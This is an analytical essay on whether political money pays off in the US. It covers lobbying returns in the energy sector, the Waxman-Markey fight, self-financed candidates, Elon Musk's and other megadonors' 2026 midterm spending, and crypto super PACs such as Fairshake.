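*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) estimates how much lobbying changes a proposal's chances of passing, which the 22,000% figure leaves out. The data cover 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, excluding those in the annual spending bills. Kang followed each policy from bill to bill, because a policy can fail in one bill and pass in another. A solar energy tax credit, for example, failed in an energy bill and then became law in the bank bailout. Only 45 of the policies passed.

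Lobbying reports show a company's total spending but not how much it spent on each policy. Kang estimated the missing amounts with a model in which four groups (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) choose how much to spend on each policy. The model assumes that each group keeps spending until an extra dollar of lobbying would bring in exactly one dollar.

On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by 0.054 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,850. The groups still earned average returns of 137 to 152% after costs, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to them. The coal group spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and valued the average policy at $802 million. To earn its estimated return of 146%, it needed to gain about $717,000 per policy, which would take a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the policy's chance of passing.

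Spending more has little effect in this model. Even in the most favourable case, a group that is alone in supporting a policy raises its chances by 0.005 percentage points with $1,000 and by 0.05 points with $3 million, a tenfold increase in effect for 3,000 times the money. Opponents have a larger effect, and can lower a policy's chances by up to 1.2 points with $3 million. This advantage disappeared when Kang tried a different formula for how lobbying affects passage, but it is still plausible because supporters have to win at every legislative stage, while opponents need to win at only one.

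Kang's model may underestimate the effect of lobbying. It predicts that about 5% of the policies nobody lobbied on would pass, but none of the 78 did. It also covers only policies that members of Congress introduced, so it leaves out any lobbying that got a policy introduced or kept one from being introduced.

Lobbying seems to have mattered far more in the fight over the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed the bill in 2009, but it failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. That is more than the $608 million the whole energy sector spent on all federal lobbying in the two years Kang studied.

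In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) estimated what each company stood to gain or lose from a climate bill by combining share prices with a prediction market, in which traders bet on whether the bill would pass. For example, if the probability of passage rose by 10 percentage points and a power company's shares fell by 1% for no other apparent reason, a proportional relationship would imply that going from no chance of passage to certainty would cost the company 10% of its value. Meng and Rode then compared these stakes with what the companies spent on lobbying.

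Companies with more at stake spent more, whichever side they were on. The expected winners outspent the expected losers, but the losers' money was more effective. Overall, lobbying lowered the bill's chances from 55% to 42%, about 240 times the average effect Kang found. Meng and Rode estimate the expected climate damage from this drop at $60 billion. A working version that Rode posted gives slightly smaller figures, a drop of up to 12 percentage points and a cost of $45 billion. It also estimates that companies earned average returns of more than 400%.

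The estimate of a 13-point fall depends on a model of the contest between the two sides. The data also leave out private companies and advocacy groups, although McMahon writes in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that listed companies did about 86% of the lobbying. McMahon adds that the researchers could not rule out the effects of other events, such as the rise of the Tea Party movement and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which left the Democrats without the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster.

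### Sales and share prices

Other researchers study whether companies that lobby more later perform better, without tracing the effect through legislation. Big companies lobby more because they are big, so a simple comparison would be misleading. To avoid this problem, Huneeus and Kim (2018), in *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, used changes in politicians' committee assignments. When a politician whose district is near a company's headquarters joins a committee that matters to the company, lobbying becomes more valuable to it, and the company presumably had no say in the appointment. They found that a 10% increase in lobbying raised revenue by 3%.

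Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina (2026), in *Long-Term Political Connections and the Returns to Corporate Lobbying*, used a similar method but defined connections by campaign contributions instead of geography. When legislators change committees, companies tend to keep giving to them and to lobby on the new committees' subjects. Among listed US companies from 2000 to 2016, 10% more lobbying raised sales by around 1.1% and capital spending by 1.4%.

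A legislator with a new committee seat might help a connected company even if it did no lobbying, and that help would then be mistaken for an effect of lobbying. Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina found that new committee seats had no effect on connected companies that didn't lobby. This suggests the method is sound but doesn't settle the matter, because companies that don't lobby may be the ones least affected by government decisions, and those would gain little from a connection to a committee member anyway.

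Share prices also suggest that investors think lobbying pays. When Congress tightened the rules on lobbyists in 2007, shares of companies that lobbied fell 0.7% over three days and 1.4% over 21 days relative to their expected performance, according to *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*. A 0.7% fall would take $70 million off the market value of a $10 billion company, far more than most companies spend on lobbying in a year.

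*The Returns to Lobbying on Trade Policy* (2025) reports that shares of companies that had lobbied for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, fell 1.68% after Donald Trump's unexpected victory in 2016 ended US participation. But this fall mostly measures how much the agreement was worth to them. Companies that stood to benefit had reason to lobby for it, and their shares would have fallen when it collapsed even if their lobbying had achieved nothing.

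### Why most companies don't lobby

Few companies lobby, which is odd if lobbying pays so well. Huneeus and Kim found that 766 of 7,646 listed companies (10%) lobbied in 2017. *Mitigating Policy Uncertainty* (Buzard, Canen and Saiegh, 2025) studied 2,492 larger or more actively traded companies around the 2020 election and found that 32% lobbied.

Researchers used the prices of stock options to examine how lobbying affects risk. Options cost more when investors expect the share price to swing, so their prices before an election show how much investors think the result could affect each company. Investors expected smaller swings at companies that lobbied, by about 12 to 22% of the average, even after the researchers adjusted for size, sector and other political activity. For example, investors expected a bigger swing at the toy maker Mattel, which reported no lobbying before the election,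 than at its rival Hasbro, which spent $400,000.

Buzard and colleagues estimated how the benefit of lobbying grows with spending. In their model, a company that spends *l* on lobbying gains (φ*l*)^δ, where φ is larger for companies with more to gain or better connections. They estimated δ at about 0.34, so doubling spending raises the benefit by only about 27%.

A company should stop adding to its lobbying budget when one more dollar brings in just one dollar, which happens when δ(φ*l*)^δ/*l* = 1. Its total benefit, (φ*l*)^δ, is then 1/δ times its spending, or about $3 for each dollar. So a company can earn an average return of about 200%, before any fixed cost, and still have nothing to gain from spending more.

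Starting to lobby costs about $12,500 in this model, close to the minimum fee of up to $15,000 that one Washington lobbying firm says its competitors charge. This is so little for a listed company that it deters only those that expect to gain very little from lobbying. The estimates imply that companies that don't lobby would gain less than about $19,000 in a quarter from doing so. The true threshold could be lower, because companies that reported less than $5,000 of lobbying count as non-lobbyists in the data. Some of the other non-lobbying companies may also get what they want through a trade association.

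A few companies therefore receive most of the benefits and do most of the spending. In Kang's data, the top tenth of energy companies and associations accounted for 76% of the sector's lobbying. Median spending was $160,000 over two years, while the average was more than $1 million.

### Gains at other companies' expense

In Grotteria's *Follow the Money* (2023), companies compete for government contracts by lobbying and by finding cheaper ways to produce, and the winner takes most of the profit. Shares in companies that lobby heavily earned 6 to 8% a year more than shares in those that lobby little. Grotteria argues that investors demand the extra return because a company that depends on political favours can lose them, so the figure does not measure how well lobbying works.

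Investors demand compensation for the political risk of companies that lobby, which makes it more expensive for these companies to raise money, and they invest less in research. Grotteria estimates that research spending would be 6% higher if investors stopped demanding this compensation. Grotteria's results seem to conflict with Buzard and colleagues' evidence that lobbying reduces risk. Both could be right if the companies with the most to lose lobby the most, and lobbying only partly protects them.

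Companies may even lobby for rules that raise their own costs. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) models an industry in which regulation makes production more expensive for everyone. A large, productive company can afford the extra cost more easily than its smaller rivals. If some of them close, it gains their customers and may end up better off under the stricter rule.

Lobbyists also cancel out some of each other's work. Kang found that when groups lobbied on both sides of an energy policy, about 20% of their combined effect was wasted this way. But Serlin and You found that a company that lobbies on tariffs can help others in the same district that don't.

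The effect of lobbying on the wider economy is less certain. Huneeus and Kim first estimated that lobbying lowered US productivity by 22%, because it lets favoured companies grow at the expense of more efficient ones. In a later version, they put the gain from eliminating lobbying at 6%. Such a large revision suggests that the result depends heavily on the model. Choi (2021), in *Lobbying, Trade, and Misallocation*, shows that lobbying can even raise productivity if the most productive companies face the heaviest taxes or other burdens and lobby to escape them.

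Estimates for single companies therefore cannot be added up. If 10% more lobbying raises one company's sales by 1.1%, partly by taking sales from competitors, then 10% more lobbying by every company would raise the whole business sector's sales by less than 1.1%.

### Why the estimates differ

The results are easier to compare as dollars gained per dollar of lobbying, which requires a rough conversion for sales. In Buzard and colleagues' data, the average company that lobbied had $14.4 billion in sales, a 9% profit margin and $1.5 million in lobbying spending. If spending 10% more on lobbying, or about $150,000, raised its sales by 1.1%, the company would gain $158 million in sales and about $14 million in profit at its usual margin.

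| Study | Gain per dollar | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | $220 | Whole benefit divided by whole cost |
| Chen and colleagues | $7.21 | Tax savings associated with $1 million of lobbying |
| Rode | More than $4 | Average gain from lobbying at all, on one very large bill |
| Buzard and colleagues | About $3 | Average gain from lobbying at all, before fixed costs |
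| Kang | About $2.40 to $2.50 | Average gain from lobbying at all |
| Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina | About $90 | Profit from a 10% increase in lobbying |

Much of the gap between the low figures and the $90 comes from assuming that companies already spend the amount on lobbying that is best for them. Kang makes this assumption, as do Buzard and colleagues, and both studies estimate the benefits partly from companies' lobbying budgets, so small budgets imply small benefits. If companies spend too little, perhaps because they fear a public backlash or hope that others will do the lobbying, these methods will understate what lobbying is worth.

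Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina's result does not depend on that assumption, but it probably applies to unusual moments, since it is hard to see why a company would otherwise pass up $90 for a dollar year after year. They study companies that lobby more because a legislator they have long supported has just gained power over an issue that matters to the company. An extra dollar is probably worth much more then than usual. A company without that relationship could not expect the same return just by spending more.

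These studies best fit the view that money buys access and works best out of public view. Supporters of the view that money buys little are right that lobbying rarely decides whether a typical proposal passes. But lobbying can still be worthwhile for the company, since a tiny change in the odds of a $500 million policy can repay the cost several times over. The evidence gives less support to the idea that organised business usually gets its way, because most proposals fail, companies often oppose each other, and most listed companies seem to have little to gain from lobbying on their own.

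The gains also tend to come from narrow provisions. Huneeus and Kim found that the median lobbied bill attracted only two interest groups, and that companies often lobbied on policies affecting a specific product. Lowry and Volkova (2025) report in *Corporate Lobbying of Bureaucrats* that 80% of the 500 largest companies lobbying Congress also lobby government agencies. They lobby agencies more when an agency investigates them or grants special exemptions from its rules, which are decisions few voters follow.

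Waxman-Markey is the main exception. It was one of the most prominent bills of its time, yet lobbying seems to have reduced its chances of passing by 13 percentage points. But the companies that prevailed wanted to keep existing law and needed only to stop the bill in the Senate.

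## Self-financed candidates, megadonors and voter backlash

Companies that lobby try mostly to influence sitting officials, while rich individuals more often try to change who holds office, by running themselves or by paying for other people's campaigns.

Candidates who pay for their own campaigns usually lose. Jennifer Steen's *Self-Financed Candidates in Congressional Elections* (2006) found that the vast majority of self-financed candidates for Congress lost. Later counts agree, but the success rate depends on who counts as self-financed. The Washington Times (2013) found that of the 1,752 candidates who had paid most of their own costs in a federal race since 1990, 42 had won, or 2.4%. Many of the 1,752 were probably minor candidates with no other source of money. Niv Sultan reported for HuffPost that among candidates who put in at least $500,000, 24% won in 2012 and 12.5% in 2016. In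 2022, 6 of the 22 largest self-financers won, according to Political Wire's *Majority of Self-Funders Lost Their Races* (2022).

These rates are not as bad as they sound, because most candidates lose however they fund their campaigns. A candidate with the same chance as each rival in a five-way primary, and then a 50% chance in the general election, would win office only 10% of the time.

In the 2026 cycle, a record 69 candidates for federal office each put more than $1 million into their own campaigns, and about two-thirds of them lost before the general election, according to NOTUS's *Self-Funders Are Still Terrible at Getting Themselves Elected* (2026). David Trone, a former congressman, spent about $25 million trying to return to the House and lost the Democratic primary in his Maryland district by 7 points. Two billionaires won Republican nominations for governor but lost in November.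 Vivek Ramaswamy, a biotech entrepreneur, put an estimated $36 million into his Ohio campaign, according to Gioino's *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (2026). He lost to the Democrat Amy Acton by 52% to 45%. In Georgia, Rick Jackson lost to the Democrat Keisha Lance Bottoms.

The most expensive failure was Michael Bloomberg's 2020 campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination. Bloomberg, who founded a financial data company, spent about $1 billion of his own money. His advertising raised his support in national polls from almost nothing to about 15%, but it stopped rising after his first televised debate. He won only the territory of American Samoa and withdrew about 100 days after entering the race. Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager, spent more than $250 million in the same contest and won no delegates.

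Some rich candidates do win. Jon Corzine, a former head of the bank Goldman Sachs, spent $62 million to become a senator for New Jersey in 2000 and $42 million to become its governor in 2005. J.B. Pritzker spent more than $170 million to become governor of Illinois in 2018. Bloomberg won three terms as mayor of New York, although he spent over $100 million on the third race and won it by less than five percentage points.

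Corzine and Pritzker were Democrats in states that usually elect Democrats, so either would probably have been the favourite once nominated, even with an ordinary budget. Their money may have mattered more in the primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. In June 2000, the month of Corzine's primary, Newsweek already put his spending at $36 million. Money more plausibly decided the general election for Rick Scott, who put more than $60 million into his 2018 Senate campaign in Florida and won by about 10,000 votes out of more than 8 million. But in a race that close, many other things could also have made the difference.

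### Why a candidate's own money seems to buy less

Brown (2009), in *Campaign Spending and Spurious Correlations*, compared candidates' own money with money they raised from others in the 134 elections for governor between 1998 and 2006. In 15 races, only one candidate put in at least $1 million of their own money, and that candidate won only 3 times. The candidate who raised more from other people won over 83% of the time.

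Brown then estimated how each kind of money related to the vote, adjusting for incumbency, population, the year and how the state voted for president. In a state of median size, his coefficients imply these gains in vote share for an extra $10 million:

| Candidate | Raised from others | Candidate's own money |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 5.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Republican | 6.2 points | 3.0 points |

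(One sentence in the paper implies effects ten times as large, but it contradicts the coefficients and the accompanying graph.)

Brown argues that donated money and a candidate's own money differ in their relationship to votes because donors choose whom to support. If the relationship came only from the advertising that money buys, its source should not matter. In his model, a donor gives when *pB* − *C* > 0, where *B* is what the donor hopes to gain, *p* is the chance that the contribution will bring it about, and *C* is the cost. For donors who want access, *p* is high whenever the candidate is likely to win, and for those who want to change policy, it is highest in a close race, so neither group has any reason to give to a candidate who is sure to lose.

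Strong candidates therefore raise more, which is the selection problem that Levitt tried to remove. But a candidate who is losing can still fund her own campaign, and may want to if she has given up a job or a safe seat to run. Brown concludes that self-financed spending is a better guide to the effect of campaign money itself, and that this effect is very small.

This may go too far, because weak candidates rely more on their own money, which makes self-financing look less effective than it is. In Brown's data, 39% of politically inexperienced challengers put in at least $50,000, compared with 13% of experienced ones. Adjusting for experience hardly changed his estimates, but experience is only one part of a candidate's strength. The true effect of campaign money probably lies somewhere between the two columns. The sample is also small, and a rough calculation from Brown's standard errors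 suggests that the gap between the columns is close to statistically significant for Democrats but could easily be due to chance for Republicans.

Steen told Sultan that inexperience is the main reason self-financers lose. *Where Self-Funders Go Wrong*, in Campaigns & Elections, reports that she has also found that candidates' chances tend to fall as they put in more of their own money. Candidates who are behind have more reason to keep spending, so this does not mean that the money drives voters away.

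Raising money may also help a candidate in ways that spending it does not. *The Money Signal* (2026), by the UC Irvine political scientist Danielle Thomsen, examines more than 2,000 decisions to drop out of a race. Experienced candidates who struggled to raise money were the most likely to leave. Thomsen argues that journalists, party leaders and other donors treat fundraising as a sign of who can win. A large cheque from the candidate does not have the same effect on voters as many donations from a broad base, according to Jennifer Lawless, a political scientist at the University of Virginia. If they are right, some of the advantage of raised money is real, because raising a lot early can attract more support and discourage rivals.

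Individual careers cannot show which of these explanations is right. Susie Lee, a Nevada Democrat, lent her campaign $655,000 in 2016 and lost. She told The Nevada Independent that the loan was a mistake, and she won a House seat in 2018 after promising not to do it again. But that race was in a different district and in a good year for Democrats.

*Self-Funding of Political Campaigns* found that in Congress, self-financers' votes were more sensitive to contributions from the interests affected, especially among Republicans. One possible reason is that many candidates lend their campaigns money instead of giving it, and winners can use later donations to repay themselves. Some voters nevertheless think that self-financed candidates are harder to buy. At a rally for Steyer's 2026 campaign for governor of California, a voter said that corporate donors generally expect something in return, according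 to HSJ Chronicle's *More Candidates Are Bankrolling Their Own Campaigns. Should Voters Be Concerned?*.

### Elon Musk from 2024 to 2026

Musk has never run for office, but he has spent more on other people's campaigns than any other donor, including about $290 million in 2024, mostly to help Donald Trump. After winning, Trump chose him to lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which set out to cut federal spending. The Senate did not have to confirm him, yet for a few months he probably had more influence over federal agencies than most members of Congress.

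Musk could have gained this influence even if his spending won Trump no votes. A president may be grateful for help that made no difference, or may want the donor's support at the next election. Musk might also have gained influence without the money, because he owned the social network X and had campaigned with Trump. Trump initially named Ramaswamy to lead DOGE alongside Musk, though Ramaswamy had given far less than $290 million.

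Influence through an ally lasts only as long as the ally wants it to. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025. Within a week he and Trump were quarrelling in public, and Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. The two later repaired their alliance.

Musk had less success with voters. In April 2025, he and groups linked to him spent more than $20 million to help Brad Schimel, the conservative candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Musk also held a rally in the state and gave away $1 million cheques. Schimel lost to Susan Crawford by 10 points, and many Democrats attributed the loss to a backlash against Musk. But a liberal candidate had won the court's previous election in 2023 by 11 points, when Musk wasn't backing her opponent. Turnout was much higher in 2025, so the attention Musk drew to the race may have mobilised both sides about equally.

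That May, Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending in future, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026), but he then spent far more. The figure of about $445 million covers only the period to 14 October 2026. *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (Political Wire, 2026) gives Bloomberg's later total of $486 million, and *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) gives CNBC's total of $515 million. Musk's super PAC refunded $20 million after the election, which may explain part of the difference.

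By mid-October, Musk had given $216 million to America PAC, which worked on Republican turnout, and $168 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans. He had also given $30 million to its House counterpart. The Senate fund passed on $158 million to a super PAC supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. In total, Musk spent more than $200 million on that race. Paxton lost by 10 points to Democrat James Talarico, in a state that had not elected a Democratic senator since 1988.

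Musk would have found it hard to change the result. If 9 million people voted, a 10-point margin is 900,000 votes, and 450,000 people would have had to switch sides to erase it. With $200 million, Musk could have spent about $444 on each of them. At Kalla and Broockman's rate of one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, that allows at most 56 cents per contact. A canvasser's visit costs several times as much.

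Nationwide, 44 of the 106 candidates Musk backed lost, according to a BBC count that Porter cites. The other 62 probably include many who would have won without him. PBS News' *Elon Musk gambled $445 million to boost Republicans in the midterms* (2026) calls his spending the midterms' worst return on investment, but nobody can calculate the return without knowing how Republicans would have done without his money. Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much, then added that the results might have been much worse if he hadn't.

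Backing only one party is also risky for a donor, because that party may lose. Democrats take control of the House and Senate in January 2027, and they have promised to investigate Musk's businesses and his ties to Trump. In Texas, Musk gave $5.5 million to the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who lost to Gina Hinojosa. During the campaign, Hinojosa went to court to obtain more than 1,000 pages of unredacted communications between Musk and Abbott's office, which she will now run. Companies whose PACs give to both parties face less of this risk.

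### Other large donors in 2026

Most of the largest donors supported Republicans and were disappointed. Cameron lists OpenSecrets' totals for donations to outside groups:

| Donor | Source of wealth | Donations | Main focus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Uihlein | Industrial supplies | $142 million | Republicans in Congress | Democrats won both chambers |
| Jeff Yass | Finance | $109 million | Ramaswamy in Ohio | Lost |
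| Miriam Adelson | Casinos | $66.1 million | Republicans in the Senate | Democrats won the Senate |
| Michael Bloomberg | Financial data | $57.9 million | Democrats in the House, governors, gun safety | Democrats won the House and most governorships |

The 25 largest individual donors to outside groups gave at least $849 million to the Republican side and $173 million to the Democratic side, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), which draws on FEC filings. They favoured the losing party by almost five to one. If Republicans had done well, the same donors would have looked powerful, as Musk did in 2024.

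Democrats were also well funded. Outside groups spent $1.71 billion on their side, slightly less than the $1.91 billion on the Republican side. Talarico raised $64 million between July and September, compared with Paxton's $18 million.

Semblen found that the candidate with more money behind them won 330 of 366 races between two nominees, or 90%, which is about normal for the House. PaidForPolitics' *2026 election results and the money behind them* (2026) covers only outside spending. The side with more outside money won 227 of 328 races, or 69%, but only 44% of the money went to winners. These figures are compatible because most races are safe and attract little outside money. The largest sums went to a few Senate races, and Republicans lost most of those despite having more outside money.

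Logan Phillips, who runs the election forecasting site Race to the White House, told Gioino that outside spending was a poor predictor of results, but that donations from individuals to candidates were a good one once he excluded PAC money and candidates' own money. Brown's explanation would fit this pattern, since donations from thousands of people are a good sign that a candidate is popular, while a super PAC may spend most where its candidate is in trouble.

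### Whether voters punish wealthy donors

Survey experiments suggest that voters trust an attack advertisement less when they know who paid for it. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, showed people an attack by an unfamiliar group and varied how much they learned about the interests behind it. People who learned the donors' identities became more supportive of the candidate under attack.

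Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler tested a fictional advertisement in 2015. They varied whether a candidate or an unknown group had sponsored it, and whether the group's donors were large or small. The advertisement worked better when it came from the unknown group than from the candidate, but naming the donors removed this advantage, according to Reuters' *A neat trick that makes political ads more effective*. When donors were named, groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones. People seem to have reacted to learning that someone had an interest in the message, rather than specifically to the donors' wealth.

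These experiments measured people's reactions to a single advertisement right after they saw it. A famous donor might provoke a stronger reaction than the names used in the experiments, especially if the opponent keeps mentioning him. The results also give donors a reason to hide behind a nonprofit with an unfamiliar name. Semblen found that 68% of outside spending in 2026 opposed a candidate rather than supporting one, so most of it paid for the kind of message these researchers tested.

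Voters have mixed reactions to self-financed candidates. In *Self-financed candidates and how voters perceive them*, partisans rated candidates lower after learning that the candidates were paying for their own campaigns, while independents rated self-financed candidates higher than others. The Brennan Center, which studies democracy and law, describes research in which voters did not seem to hold self-financing against candidates.

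Voters dislike the rules that allow so much spending. In a poll cited by The Nation (2025), 79% of Americans opposed *Citizens United*, one of the two 2010 rulings on independent spending. In November 2026, Montana voters approved a measure against corporate political spending by nearly two to one, according to TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026). But people who oppose the rules may not change their votes because of them. A Republican who dislikes super PACs still has to choose between a Republican and a Democrat, and super PACs may be helping both.

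Talarico tried to turn this dislike into votes. In one advertisement, he stood in front of a wall of televisions, each playing a different attack ad that Musk had paid for, and said Musk was trying to buy the election. Phillips said he had heard Republicans call it one of the best advertisements of the cycle. Talarico said his win had sent Musk a message that "Texas is not for sale", according to CBS News' *Talarico says his Texas Senate win sends message to Elon Musk* (2026).

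The advertisement may have worked, but it cannot explain Talarico's large fundraising lead, since Musk's spending on the race began only in September. It was also risky because many Texans still admired Musk as an entrepreneur. Mesa reports that Talarico's team had not originally planned to campaign against Musk.

Other Democrats refused donations from corporate PACs. *The Midterms Proved Democrats Don’t Need Corporate Money to Win* (End Citizens United, 2026) gives the example of Randy Villegas, who beat a Republican incumbent, David Valadao, in California. Villegas raised $5.6 million, over 90% of it from individuals, while corporate PACs gave Valadao more than $600,000. End Citizens United campaigns for limits on political money, and it chose examples of candidates who refused corporate PAC money and won. Testing whether refusing helped would also require counting candidates who refused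 and lost. Corporate PAC money was also a small part of this race, on which outside groups spent $28.2 million.

### Backlash or a national swing

A national swing to the Democrats explains most of these results more simply. In PaidForPolitics' data, Democrats won 20 of the 21 races with the most outside spending, excluding Alaska, which had no declared winner. The exception was Nebraska, where the Republican beat an independent. Outside groups had spent more on the Democrat in 7 of the 20 races and more on the Republican in the other 13. In these races, party predicted the winner far better than outside spending did.

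The campaigns' own advertisements also suggest that billionaires were not the main issue. In Semblen's study of online advertisements that argued a case, 41% raised the economy or the cost of living, the most common topic on both sides. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after a campaign focused on energy costs and data centres.

Texas is the best place to look for a backlash, because Musk spent the most there and Talarico attacked him for it. Trump won the state by about 14 points in 2024 and Talarico won it by 10, a shift in the margin of about 24 points. But the margin also shifted by more than 18 points in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18, when the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate race. Outside groups spent about the same on each side there, and Musk was not a central figure.

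If South Carolina is a fair comparison, factors particular to the Texas race account for fewer than 6 points of the change there. Some of those points probably came from Talarico's strengths and from Paxton, whom the Texas House impeached in 2023 and the state Senate acquitted. Even if anger at Musk accounted for all of them, Talarico would have won by more than 4 points without it.

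## Crypto and AI industry super PACs in 2024 and 2026

Party explains most of the 2026 results, so the number of winners a donor backed is weak evidence of the money's effect. Some industries back candidates from both parties over a single issue, and their spending is better judged by what happens to the law on that issue. The cryptocurrency industry began backing candidates this way on a large scale in 2024, and parts of the AI industry copied it in 2026.

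### Fairshake's method in 2024

Fairshake is a super PAC whose main donors are the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It had raised more than $200 million by October 2024, according to The Intercept (2024). As of August, crypto companies had made nearly half of all corporate donations in that year's elections.

Fairshake and its affiliates spent $131 million on 71 congressional races in 2024, according to Duong, a researcher at Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for tighter financial regulation. One affiliate, Defend American Jobs, supports Republicans, and another, Protect Progress, supports Democrats. They spent heavily in primaries, usually those of the party likely to hold the seat, and often on candidates who were already likely to win.

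Most of the advertisements were not about crypto. Few voters choose a candidate based on crypto regulation, so advertisements about other issues probably persuade more of them, and the candidates still know who paid.

Backing likely winners gave Fairshake allies in Congress at a low price and raised its win rate. Crypto super PACs spent on 58 candidates in 2024, and 53 of them won, according to The Texas Tribune. Molly White, a technology writer and critic of the industry, looked at a similar list, the 39 candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) points out that 32 of them were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning.

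The crypto super PAC Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost in California's Senate primary. Crypto groups then spent more than $40 million in Ohio to defeat Sherrod Brown, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and a long-standing critic of the industry. That was over four times what they spent on any other Senate race, according to The Republic's *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies*. Brown lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno.

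$40 million is a lot to spend on one seat, but as a warning to the other 534 members of Congress, it comes to about $75,000 each. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, made the warning explicit when he said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

The money may not have decided the race. Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate, losing by less than 4 points while Trump won Ohio by about 11. But the spending can still serve as a warning if other politicians believe it beat him. Fairshake took credit almost immediately, and Tim Scott, the Republican who succeeded Brown as committee chair, told an industry audience in 2025 that the industry had "literally" put Moreno in the Senate.

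### What the industry got

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase in February 2025, and its long case against Ripple ended that August. In July 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, tokens that companies back with dollars to keep their value steady. The crypto industry supported the act because it expected clear rules to encourage people to use stablecoins.

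The industry has not yet got the law it wants most, the Clarity Act, which would set rules for trading in most other crypto tokens and settle which agency regulates them. The House passed it in 2025, but *Analysis-Crypto donors navigate mid-term spending dilemma after Senate bill defeat* (Lang, 2026) reports that every Senate Democrat and a handful of Republicans voted against taking it up in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) gives the vote as 49 to 50. Trump has crypto businesses, and Democrats wanted tighter limits on officeholders' crypto dealings.

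The bill was still pending in mid-November. Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of its main supporters, argued that it closed a loophole Democrats had complained about (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again with Democrats in control of both chambers.

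The change of president explains the SEC's retreat better than Fairshake's spending, because presidents choose who leads the SEC and Fairshake spent its money on Congress. Some of Fairshake's donors have also supported Trump directly. Duong notes that Andreessen Horowitz has given to Trump's super PAC since the election. But even without donations, Trump's businesses gave him a reason to go easy on the industry.

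The GENIUS Act is harder to credit to the president alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans had only 53. About 47% of the Democrats in Congress voted for it, according to Bankless, a crypto newsletter. Adam Green, who co-founded a progressive campaign group, told The Texas Tribune that the crypto industry's spending had "a chilling effect" on politicians who might have regulated it. But Democrats had other reasons to vote yes. Some represented many crypto owners, and others thought a fast-growing market needed some rules, even weak ones.

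An earlier vote helps to separate these explanations. In May 2024, six months before Brown's defeat, the House passed a bill much like the Clarity Act with support from about a third of Democrats. In 2025, according to Bankless, 37% of House Democrats voted for the Clarity Act. If Brown's defeat had badly frightened Democrats, their support should have risen more. This comparison doesn't rule out that money influenced the votes, because Fairshake had already built up its campaign funds and attacked Porter before the first one.

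As with lobbying, even a small effect could have justified the expense. If the new law and the friendlier SEC were worth $10 billion to Fairshake's donors, $131 million would have paid for itself by raising the chance of getting both by 1.3 percentage points.

### A 92% win rate in 2026

Crypto groups spent $168 million on the 2026 elections, about $155 million of it through Fairshake and its two affiliates, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* (2026). The Fairshake network leaned towards Republicans. It spent roughly $75 million supporting them and $30 million supporting Democrats, plus $36 million opposing Democrats, partly in Democratic primaries (Grigera Naón, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, 2026).

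After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, split the races by how close they were:

| Type of race | Races | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was the favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Total in White's count | 92 | 84 | 91% |
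| Fairshake's own count | 93 | 86 | 92% |

A super PAC with no influence could have had almost as high a win rate. If each favourite Fairshake backed had a 97% chance of winning and each of its other candidates had a 50% chance, they would be expected to win about 81 of the 92 races, or 88%. Fairshake could also have raised its win rate to 96% by spending $50,000 on each of another 100 certain winners, a total of $5 million.

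White also found that about half of the network's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. This figure can understate the money's influence, since super PACs often spend most on candidates who are in trouble. Three general election defeats, in Ohio, Michigan and Wisconsin, account for $58.6 million, or most of the money spent on losing candidates, and most of that was spent in Ohio.

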